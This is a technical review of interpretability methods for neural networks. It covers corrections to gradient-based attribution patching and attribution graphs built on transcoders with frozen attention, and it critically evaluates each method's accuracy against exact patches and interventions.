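$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\, (g_j - g_k)$$

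This is small when the softmax is saturated, but also when the head divides its attention among several positions whose values have the same effect on the output, because $g_j - g_k$ is then close to 0 for each of them. Lowering the score of one position just moves attention to the others. Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*.

*Gradient interaction modifications* (GIM) recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature in the backward pass. Dividing the scores by a larger constant before the softmax makes the weights more even. Positions that had almost no weight then count for more in the sum, and their values are more likely to differ.

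Suppose a head attends to three positions with scores 4, 4 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The table shows the effects of lowering one or both of the high scores to 0. The last column uses a temperature of 2 and leaves out a constant factor shared by all the scores.

| Scores lowered | Exact | Ordinary gradient | Gradient at higher temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.009 | −0.018 | −0.119 |
| Both | −0.324 | −0.036 | −0.237 |

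The higher temperature gives a much better estimate of the joint effect but a much worse estimate of the single effect. Edin and colleagues intend this because they want to estimate what happens when several interacting components change at once.

GIM makes two more changes in the backward pass. It holds normalisation denominators constant, and it halves the gradient wherever two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied, such as queries and keys. Edin and colleagues justify the halving with an example in which the input $X$ is 3, the query is $4X$ and the key is $5X$, so the score is 180. Setting $X$ to zero removes all 180, but the gradient times the change is 360, so halving makes the estimate exact. However, activation patching rarely sets anything to zero. If $X$ falls from 3 to 2, the score drops by 100. The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 120 and the halved gradient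 gives 60. In this example, halving is more accurate only if the patch removes more than half of $X$.

GIM needs one backward pass, like ordinary attribution patching. Edin and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on the circuit track of the same benchmark. Zhang and Wang compared its estimates with exact patches of individual heads and measured the error on the five heads with the largest effects. GIM was worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On the "Mary" prompts in GPT-2, it raised the error from 18% to 55%. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, not limited to the top five heads, it reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.6%, so it can improve estimates for single components. But its benchmark results are not evidence that its scores predict the effects of individual patches.

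### Freezing factors in the backward pass

*Relevance patching* keeps the formula for attribution patching but changes the derivatives. It runs the model normally, then holds some factors constant in the backward pass. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides a network's output among its inputs:

$$\text{LN}(x) \to \frac{x - \mu(x)}{[\sigma(x)]} \qquad\qquad \text{GeLU}(x) \to x \cdot [\Phi(x)]$$

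The square brackets mark the constants, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which acts as GeLU's gate. In models whose MLPs multiply two vectors, relevance patching also halves the gradient through the product. The extra computation is negligible.

*RelP* lists a rule for freezing attention weights too, but none of its experiments used it. Freezing the weights would give every query and key an estimated effect of zero. The results below therefore support freezing denominators and activation gates in the backward pass, but say nothing about freezing attention. They show the correlation with activation patching over 100 "Mary" prompts, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching:

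| Model | MLP outputs | Residual stream | Attention outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.20 → 0.99 | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.55 → 0.99 | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 → 0.96 | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 → 0.95 | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.91 → 0.95 | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 → 0.62 | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 |

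Relevance patching improved greatly on the ordinary gradient for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For attention outputs, the ordinary gradient was already good in most models, and relevance patching was slightly worse in GPT-2 small. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, all three correlations for relevance patching were below 0.65. Even a high correlation doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size.

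*RelP* also used the method to find circuits of sparse autoencoder features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits recovered about as much of the model's performance as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps.

### Why a frozen map can beat the true gradient

These results are possible because the gradient is the best linear approximation only for small changes. Patches are not small, so the deliberately altered gradient used in relevance patching can be more accurate.

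For GeLU, the frozen slope $\Phi(x)$ equals $\text{GeLU}(x)/x$, the slope of the straight line from zero to the recorded point, so it is exact for a patch that sets the input to zero. It can also help with other large changes. For example, if a patch moves the input from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1.00. The frozen slope predicts a rise of 0.32, while the true slope predicts a fall of 0.17 because GeLU is decreasing at −1.

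The denominator has an even larger effect when a patch replaces the whole residual stream. In the earlier example, the stream was $(3, 4)$ and the readout added the two normalised entries. If the second prompt has the stream $(4, -3)$, which has the same length but a different direction, the readout falls from 1.980 to 0.283, a change of −1.697. Freezing the denominator gives exactly this change, because the denominator is the same for both streams. The true gradient gives +0.283, which has the wrong sign.

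The gradient fails here because it extrapolates linearly from the start of the step. The first part of the step from $(3, 4)$ to $(4, -3)$ shortens the residual stream, which shrinks the denominator, and the gradient extends that shrinkage over the whole step. But the stream later lengthens again, and the denominator returns to its original value. Two prompts built from the same template may well have residual streams of similar length, in which case freezing the denominator is close to correct.

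This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but it must be incomplete, because attribution patching on the residual stream did not improve when Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 small. Perhaps errors from the MLPs hide the benefit of fixing LayerNorm until they are fixed too. Edin and colleagues similarly found that freezing denominators and halving products together gave considerably larger gains than either change alone. *RelP* reports only the combined effect of its rules, not how much each one contributes.

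### Adding the second derivative

Zhang and Wang keep the true gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$\hat{\Delta}_2 = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

The matrix $H$ of second derivatives is far too large to compute, but the formula uses only the vector $H\delta$, called a *Hessian-vector product*. One backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the gradient in the direction $\delta$. On Pythia-410M this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

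For larger patches, the method divides the path into $K$ equal steps and sums the first- and second-order terms computed at the start of each step. In theory, the bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$.

The head with values 1 and −1 shows what the extra term can fix. The second score is always 0:

| Change in the first score | Exact | First order | Second order | Second order, five steps | Recomputed softmax |
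|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 → 0 | −0.762 | −0.420 | −0.740 | −0.765 | −0.762 |
| 4 → 0 | −0.964 | −0.141 | −0.414 | −0.962 | −0.964 |
| 8 → 0 | −0.999 | −0.005 | −0.027 | −0.952 | −0.999 |
| 0 → 8 | 0.999 | 4.000 | 4.000 | 1.048 | 0.999 |

One second-order step works well for the moderately saturated head but barely helps for the strongly saturated one, because the curve is so flat at the recorded point that its slope and curvature are both close to zero. In the last row, the softmax starts at its steepest point, where the second derivative is exactly zero, so the correction changes nothing. Taking five steps corrects the estimates in all four rows, but recomputing the softmax is exact and takes much less compute.

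In real models, the correction often reduces the error substantially. It lowered the median error for attention heads from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 7.4% to 0.8% in Gemma 2 2B. One head in GPT-2, which detects repeated names in the "Mary" prompts, has an exact effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of all the heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Adding the second-order term raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. This makes the head much easier to find, but the estimate is still only about half the true effect.

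The heads with the largest effects are harder. This is the error on the top five:

| Model and task | First order | Second order | Second order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, "Mary" prompts | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, "Mary" prompts | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, "Mary" prompts | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

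On Pythia-410M's "Mary" prompts, a single step overshoots and more than doubles the error. On the factual prompts, no version helps much. Even integrating along each head's own path, which should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, leaves a 64% error for Pythia-410M after ten steps. On the "Mary" prompts, that method's error is 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. If more steps don't reduce the error, part of it probably comes from something other than curvature, but Zhang and Wang don't identify another source.

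The cost is also less favourable than it looks. A separate Hessian-vector product for each component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas patching the component exactly takes one forward pass. The method saves compute only if one product serves all the components, which is how Zhang and Wang describe the computation. But when all components change together, the part of the product that belongs to component $i$ gives

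$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta_i^{\top} \sum_j H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

This sum includes the interactions between component $i$ and every other component, which do not affect the result of patching $i$ alone. In the example $M = u + v - uv$, the sum gives each component a correction of −0.5, the same score as the joint path in EAP-IG, although patching either component alone has no effect. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in a later paper, where random probes of the second derivatives pick up interactions as noise.

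### The reliability score

The second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang's reliability score is its size relative to the first-order estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H\, \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A high score means that the estimate is unreliable, despite the score's name. When the score is above about 1, curvature could change the estimate's sign. In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. By these figures, about 3% of the unflagged estimates were wrong by more than half, compared with 16% of all estimates.

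For the first three rows of the softmax example, the scores are 0.76, 1.93 and 4.00, so the threshold flags all three. The 4.00 belongs to the strongly saturated head, whose error the second-order term could barely reduce, so the score can detect errors that the correction can't fix. The score can also miss a large error. For the patch from 0 to 8, the estimate is four times too large, but the score is zero because the second derivative is zero.

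Zhang and Wang propose computing the score for every component and applying the second-order correction only to the flagged ones. They report that on the "Mary" prompts in GPT-2, this captures 97% of the gain with 28% of the compute. But the score and the correction use the same Hessian-vector product, so computing the score already gives the correction. Flagging saves compute only if the next step requires more of it, as a multi-step correction or an exact patch does. The exact patch is the better choice, because it takes less compute than a separate multi-step correction and has no error.

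### Does local or downstream curvature cause the error?

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the network downstream of the patch. They argue that earlier corrections, including AtP* and GIM, can't be complete because these use only the local curvature at the patched component.

Their evidence comes mainly from MLP neurons patched before the activation function. If $z$ is the neuron's input and $a = f(z)$ its output, the chain rule gives

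$$\frac{d^2 M}{dz^2} = f''(z)\, \frac{dM}{da} + f'(z)^2\, \frac{d^2 M}{da^2}$$

The first term is the local curvature, $f''(z)$, multiplied by the gradient from the rest of the network, $dM/da$, and the second is the downstream curvature. Zhang and Wang report a near-zero correlation between the left-hand side and $f''(z)$ alone. But $dM/da$ differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so the correlation could be low even if the first term dominated. The local correction they test, $\tfrac{1}{2} f''(z)\delta^2$, also leaves out $dM/da$, which may be one reason it did worse than no correction.

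Their own results suggest that the local nonlinearity matters a lot for these neurons. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error of attribution patching was 35.4% for neurons patched before the activation function and 6.2% for those patched after it. The rest of the network is the same in both cases, so most of the error came from the activation function. Adding the second-order term when patching before the activation function reduced the error only to 15.6%. Patching after it, as Kramár and colleagues do, works better and needs no extra computation.

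The criticism of AtP* is also misdirected. A head's softmax *is* downstream of its queries and keys, and AtP* recomputes it exactly instead of approximating its curvature. Zhang and Wang patch only head outputs, MLP neurons and larger vectors, not queries or keys. They had to write their own version of AtP*, which reduced the error for attention heads by 34%, compared with 77% for the second-order correction. This comparison is weak evidence about AtP* itself, because they describe their version differently. They say it linearises the softmax, which AtP* was designed to avoid, and drops gradients for components that change activation region, whereas AtP* blocks gradients one layer at a time.

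The two accounts are consistent if we consider each type of component separately. For queries, keys and neurons patched before the activation function, the next operation is a sharp nonlinearity, and computing it exactly removes much of the error. A head's output has no such operation immediately after it, so its error must come from later layers. Neither the softmax correction for the head's own queries and keys nor a different patching point can reduce that error.

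### Learning the error from exact patches

Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, patches a few components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the rest, without trying to model the nonlinearity. On a single prompt, it samples components with both large and small estimates, takes the median error and adds it to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates.

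The method uses the median error because a few components have huge errors. If five sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median is 0.02 but the mean is 0.096, and correcting by the mean would make most estimates worse. The sample also has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error of only the components with the largest estimates, the correction increased the total error in eight of nine settings.

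With 256 exact patches per MLP layer, Guided-AP reduced the mean error in Gemma 2 9B by 17% to 26%, compared with using the same time to patch only the neurons with the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 is about 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14% to 18%. These gains are modest, and adding the same number to every unchecked estimate can't change their order unless they are ranked by absolute value. Both methods also found nearly all of the ten largest effects already. The correction is therefore more useful for estimating the sizes of many small effects than for finding the main components.

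Researchers who study many prompts of one type can learn a separate correction for each component. For attention heads on factual prompts, these corrections cut the error in the average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, but on the "Mary" prompts in Qwen2.5-7B they increased it by 52%. Zhang and colleagues link this increase to biased sampling, since the method had measured each head on prompts where its estimate was large. They project that the exact patches used to learn the corrections become worthwhile only after 500 to 2,700 prompts, and that for shorter studies it is better to patch the largest estimates directly.

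### Choosing a correction

If there are few enough components to patch each one, as with GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the researcher doesn't need a correction. For larger sets, the choice of correction depends first on whether the researcher wants the effects of single patches or a circuit whose parts act together.

The first corrections to try for single patches add almost no computation. They are recomputing the softmax for queries and keys, patching neurons after the activation function, and, for MLP outputs and the residual stream, freezing the denominators and activation gates in the backward pass. For attention outputs, the ordinary gradient is the default unless a few exact patches show that freezing works better in the model being studied. The next step is to run exact patches on the components with the largest estimates and on a random sample of the others. If the errors in the sample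 mostly have the same sign, it makes sense to add their median to the unchecked estimates. If the sample contains effects that the estimates missed entirely, the options are to try GradDrop or to use the reliability score to choose more components to patch. A second-order correction is worth trying for head outputs when there are too many to patch, but worth keeping only if it reduces the error on the sample.

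EAP-IG and GIM are suitable methods for finding a circuit, and the result should be tested by running the whole circuit. Both methods include interactions in their scores by design, so whether those scores agree with individual patches does not show whether the circuit works.

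## Attribution graphs built on frozen attention and normalisation

Activation patching and its gradient estimates measure how much a component affects the output, but not what it computes or which later components use the result. Researchers use *attribution graphs* to trace both on a single prompt. Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation denominators leaves the MLPs nonlinear, so Ameisen and colleagues also replace the MLPs with transcoders.

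### A sparse substitute for the MLPs

A transcoder replaces the original MLP with sparse features, so a path between layers runs through those features. Each active feature adds a fixed vector scaled by its activation.

Ameisen and colleagues mostly use a *cross-layer* transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

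$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell) \qquad\quad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the true output $y^\ell$, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

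One way to test the transcoder is to replace every MLP with it and run the model. This *replacement model* has no frozen parts and no correction for errors. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, its top token matched the original's on about 50% of prompts. These prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, but full replacement still often changes the answer. Errors build up from layer to layer because each layer's features are computed from a residual stream that earlier replacements have distorted, and the transcoder was not trained on such inputs.

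### Building the local replacement model

To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate *local replacement model* for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and record its attention patterns, normalisation denominators, residual streams and MLP outputs $y^\ell$.
2. Run the transcoder on the recorded residual streams to get the feature activations and the predicted outputs $\hat{y}^\ell$.
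3. Compute the *error term* $\varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$ for every layer and position, and treat it as a constant.
4. Make a copy of the model in which every MLP output is $\hat{y}^\ell + \varepsilon^\ell$, and every attention pattern and denominator keeps its recorded value.

The features' thresholds are the only nonlinear operations left in this copy. Between features, the model only adds vectors and multiplies them by constants.

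### What an edge measures

The graph has nodes for active features, input token embeddings, error terms and output logits. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (u_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\; v_t$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt, and $u_s^\ell$ is the vector the source writes to layer $\ell$ per unit of activation. The vector $v_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ carries a vector from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position and layer. It is the Jacobian of the original model with attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs treated as constants.

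$J_\ell$ is a sum over all routes between the two points. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through a head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and the frozen attention weight and divides it by the frozen denominator. No route passes through an MLP, so if the source affects the target through an intermediate MLP, the graph shows this as two edges joined by another feature.

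For example, suppose a feature with activation 2 reaches its target through a single head. The attention weight is 0.6, the normalisation denominator is 2, and the product of the source's vector, the OV matrix and the target's reading direction is 5. The edge is then 2 × 0.6 × 5 / 2 = 3. The edges into a feature, plus a constant offset, add up to its *preactivation*, the value before the threshold is applied. If the target's preactivation is 4 and its threshold is 1.5, removing the source leaves 1, which is below the threshold, so the target's activation falls from 4 to 0, although the edge is only 3. Even within the local replacement model, then, an edge doesn't always equal the effect of removing its source.

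The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, features on "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote each word's first letter in the right place, and these activate features for saying "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where heads attend, which the graph can't show for the same reason that such graphs fail on induction and multiple-choice prompts. QK attributions are one way to explain where heads attend.

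Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to one, and call the resulting matrix $N$. The influence of each node on every other, along paths of any length, is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Keeping only the nodes with the most influence on the output typically makes the graph ten times smaller while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained. Because influence uses absolute values, it can't show cancellation. If one feature raises another by 3 along one path and lowers it by 3 along another path, its influence is high, but removing it leaves the second feature unchanged.

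### Why the exact output proves nothing about the mechanism

On the prompt it was built for, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original model, because $\hat{y} + (y - \hat{y}) = y$ whatever the transcoder predicts. The outputs would match even if the transcoder had random weights or no features at all. Like Golden's reconstruction of a model's output from frozen matrices, the match is an algebraic identity, so it only confirms that the code works.

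Small error terms rule out a useless transcoder, but they don't show that its features interact as the model's own parts do. Suppose that in the original model, A activates B and B activates C. A transcoder could instead learn that A activates both B and C directly. If the three always occur together in ordinary text, its reconstruction can be perfect. The difference appears only when someone suppresses B, which turns off C in the original model but not in the replacement model.

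Cross-layer transcoders make this kind of shortcut easy, because one feature can write to every later layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with per-layer transcoders, which each replace a single MLP, contains a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces the chain with features at layer 1. The result is easier to read, and much of what is removed is repeated amplification, which a model may need to keep old information readable as the residual stream grows. However, the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph does not show. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if these features also reinforce each other in the original model, the cross-layer version is unfaithful to it.

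### Testing a graph with interventions

The researchers test whether the original model behaves as a graph predicts by changing a feature's activation and measuring how later features and the output respond. A cross-layer feature complicates this test because it writes to several layers. Suppose it adds one unit to the MLP output at layer 2 and one at layer 3, and the original layer 3 produced its unit by copying the one from layer 2. If we add a unit at both layers during a forward pass, layer 3 also copies the new unit from layer 2, so the total change is three units instead of two.

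*Constrained patching* avoids this double counting. The researcher chooses a range of layers, computes in advance what their MLP outputs would be with the feature changed and everything else as recorded, and holds the outputs at those values. MLPs after that range respond normally. *Iterative patching* also recomputes the features inside the range, so it includes more of the intervention's effects, but repeatedly encoding and decoding the features can compound errors.

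Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching to ablate every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts. For each pair of features, they compared the source's influence on the target with the relative change in the target's activation when the source was ablated. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72, so the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect which others. The comparison leaves out the sign of the effect, so it can't show whether a feature that seems to excite another in fact inhibits it.

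A second test compared the whole local replacement model with the original by perturbing both at a single token position, for instance by changing an earlier feature, and measuring how their activations changed from the unperturbed run. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Across different layers and kinds of perturbation, the cosine similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8.

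These two numbers are consistent, because two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared distance of 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4. One layer after the perturbation, the difference in direction is therefore enough to explain the whole error, and the lengths may be about right. Over the following layers, the directions drift apart gradually, while the lengths diverge so far that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic.

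They suspect that the frozen denominators cause the errors in size. In the original model, a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream raises the denominator, so later layers read the stream at a smaller scale. In the local replacement model, the denominator stays fixed and this rescaling doesn't happen. If every layer writes back 20% of the perturbation it reads, ten layers make the perturbation 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 times as large. A frozen denominator also gives a layer an input with the right direction but the wrong length, which would explain why the sizes are less accurate than the directions. But transcoder errors compound too, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. Repeating it with the denominators recomputed in the local replacement model would separate them.

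Larger transcoders matched the original slightly worse in direction and clearly worse in size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs better. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor substitute for an intervention test.

### What the intervention tests leave out

In both tests, Ameisen and colleagues held the *original* model's attention patterns at their recorded values too. This makes sense for checking the transcoders, but it means neither the 0.72 nor the 0.8 includes any error from freezing attention. That error could be substantial, since freezing attention removed 39% of the total effect when Tanyel and Ayvaz patched along learned directions. Transcoder features are also learned directions, although they are trained to reconstruct MLP outputs, not to have a large effect.

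Some of the agreement is also nearly guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a token. With attention frozen, A acts on B through almost the same fixed linear map in both models, so suppressing A is almost certain to suppress B. It is completely certain to do so if the patched range ends at the layer where B reads the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and regard only the knock-on effects, here those on C and the token, as a real test. The correlation of 0.72 covers all pairs of features, including directly connected ones, so the correlation for knock-on effects alone may be lower.

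The case studies include some informative successes. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the attribution graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Inverting the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit pathway but left the size pathways mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The exact answers are harder to explain. If the model had added the remaining 9 to itself, that would explain the 8 in 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But inverting the features for 9 should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, and the model answered 91.

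In attribution-graph case studies, researchers usually perturb groups of related features and check only whether each effect has the expected direction. They also try several layer ranges and use the one with the largest effect. They describe this validation as very coarse. It can therefore succeed in most case studies even though the local replacement model predicts effect sizes badly after a few layers.

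### Error terms, inactive features and steering strengths

An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops wherever it contributes a lot. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a malware request written with scrambled capitals and misspellings, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error terms, so the graph can't show what activated the refusal features. They suggest the transcoder does badly here because the prompt is so unlike ordinary text.

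The error term is also frozen. Suppose features account for 8 of the 10 units that an MLP writes in response to an earlier signal. If an intervention removes that signal, the original MLP may write nothing, but the local replacement model still adds the 2 unexplained units. Low error on the recorded prompt reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because the error may grow when the features change.

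Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their being off helps explain the output. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress, and it answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because these features are off. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about the invented "Michael Batkin" and keeping features that were active on at least one of the two. They expect such pairs of prompts to be important in future work. Another suggestion is to ablate active features one by one and see which inactive ones turn on. Both methods take extra work, and the first requires the researcher to guess which comparison matters.

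The interventions also often have to be surprisingly strong. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output meaningfully, so the researchers set them to the negative of their original value or beyond. In the "DAG" example, inverting the feature for a second letter "A" had only a minor effect, and a clear effect required multiplying its activation by −5. The researchers argue that the features do play the expected roles but that the experiments capture only part of the mechanism, because constrained patching covers a limited range of layers and several similar features often share a role. This explanation is reasonable, but a stronger intervention also moves the model further from any state it would normally reach. A clear effect that appears only at −5 supports the direction of the pathway but gives little evidence about its normal size.

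### Replications on open models

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, describe replications on smaller models with public weights. The graph for Gemma-2-2B completing "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" shows Texas features activating features for saying "Austin", along with a direct path from Dallas to Austin. They find the graphs generally sensible, but some components are uninterpretable and error terms often block the important paths.

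Transcoder designs can be compared by *replacement score*, the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the input tokens rather than to error terms. On GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders scored higher than per-layer ones even with the same number of parameters, although the difference wasn't dramatic. On one prompt in Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and the per-layer ones 0.37.

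Two of their experiments show that a more accurate substitute doesn't always give a better graph. In the first, they added a linear connection from the MLP's input to the transcoder's output. This lowered the reconstruction error, but on GPT-2 it generally didn't raise the replacement score, perhaps because the connection also passes on errors from earlier layers. In the second, they trained the transcoders further to bring the whole replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. This reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. Neither experiment tested whether the graphs had become more faithful under intervention, which the replacement score doesn't measure.

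Lindsey and colleagues also found that transcoders can break up a geometric structure that the original model uses. Other researchers have evidence that transformers represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show something like a lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of digits. The table may give the right output on every prompt and still miss the model's general method, partly because transcoder training rewards accurate outputs from a few features rather than preserving geometry. Each graph also traces only one calculation, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

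### One node for a whole conversation turn

Graphs with nodes at every token become unmanageable on long conversations. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) avoids this by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream averaged over each turn (one user or assistant message). Its graphs for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct use autoencoders at four layers, and each edge estimates the first-order effect of one feature on another.

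Der and colleagues tested the edges on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. For the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, they added a vector of length 1 along the source feature's direction at every token of its turn, and measured the change in the target's preactivation. They repeated this for turn-averaged features, ordinary per-token features and a hybrid of the two, making 36,000 interventions in total. The sign of the effect matched the sign of the edge almost 100% of the time overall, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. The edge weights also correlated with the sizes of the effects, but less so in longer conversations. They attribute this to higher-order effects that a first-order estimate omits.

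The way they compare the two quantities may also lower the correlations. For a turn-averaged feature with activation $\alpha$ in a turn of $T$ tokens, the edge weight $w$ and the first-order prediction $\hat{o}$ for their intervention are related by

$$w = \frac{\alpha}{T}\, \hat{o}$$

The intervention always adds a vector of length 1, while the edge weight scales with the feature's activation. Two features with activations of 2 and 8, in turns of the same length, could therefore have the same effect under the intervention but weights that differ by a factor of four. Even a perfectly linear model would then give a correlation below 1. Longer conversations may contain turns of more varied lengths, which could explain part of the decline. The difference in scaling doesn't affect the agreement in sign, but that agreement covers only the strongest edges, whose signs a small error is least likely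 to reverse.

In one 14-turn conversation, the model first refused a request, later complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The turn-averaged graph traced this output back through a feature for jailbreak attempts to features for nuclear weapons and AI safety disclaimers. The per-token graph traced it to features such as "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which offered no coherent explanation. But the per-token edges had the higher rank correlation with the interventions, so the graph that is easier to understand isn't necessarily the more accurate one.

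As conversations got longer, the replacement score rose but the correlation with interventions fell. A graph can therefore attribute more of the output to features even as its edges become less accurate.

### A graph for an image generator

DifFRACT, the method of Mazur and colleagues, applies the same construction to FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into an image over four denoising steps. Its early blocks process text and image tokens in separate streams, which exchange information only through attention. The researchers trained 32 transcoders, one per stream for each of the first 16 blocks. Each graph explains the preactivation of one chosen feature at one denoising step, so it can also explain why the feature stayed inactive, though the sources it includes must still be active.

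They compared the original and simplified models' final outputs in the compressed form that FLUX decodes into an image. With frozen attention, frozen denominators and error terms at one denoising step, the mean cosine similarity was between 0.985 and 1.000, depending on the step. The construction guarantees this agreement, and the small shortfall comes from rounding errors that later steps amplify. A more informative test of the transcoders used them at all four steps, without error terms or frozen parts. The similarity was then 0.784, and the images kept their general composition and style but differed in fine details. After pruning, features accounted for 84% of the quantity explained in graphs for text features, but only 46% in graphs for image features, where error terms accounted for 30%.

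The interventions are a stricter test of frozen attention than those on the 18-layer model, because Mazur and colleagues let the rest of the model, including attention, run normally. However, they judged the effects on the finished image, after 41 further blocks that the graphs don't cover. They also multiplied activations by large negative numbers, often −30 or lower.

In one example, the graph for a cat feature contained a text feature that was active on the word "dog" and had many negative edges. Mazur and colleagues interpreted this text feature as suppressing cats on dog prompts. On 36 images from such prompts, suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat once, and inverting the text feature alone never did. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of the images. The combined intervention used weaker settings, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but the extra effect is hard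 to explain unless the text feature matters.

The researchers also tested whether the graph chooses features better than simpler methods do. FLUX often draws objects in their usual colour whatever the prompt asks for, such as a red stop sign when the prompt asks for a white one. In each condition except the first two in the table, they suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and varied only how they chose those three. An annotator who didn't know the condition judged 240 images for each:

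| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| With three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| With three that stand out from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| With three most often active alongside red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| With three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph produced the right colour 5.4 percentage points more often than co-activation, but this difference isn't statistically significant. Its clearer benefit is that it destroyed fewer objects. The graph therefore finds useful features even when attention can respond, but co-activation does nearly as well while ignoring the connections between features, so successful colour changes are only modest evidence that the graph's edges are right.

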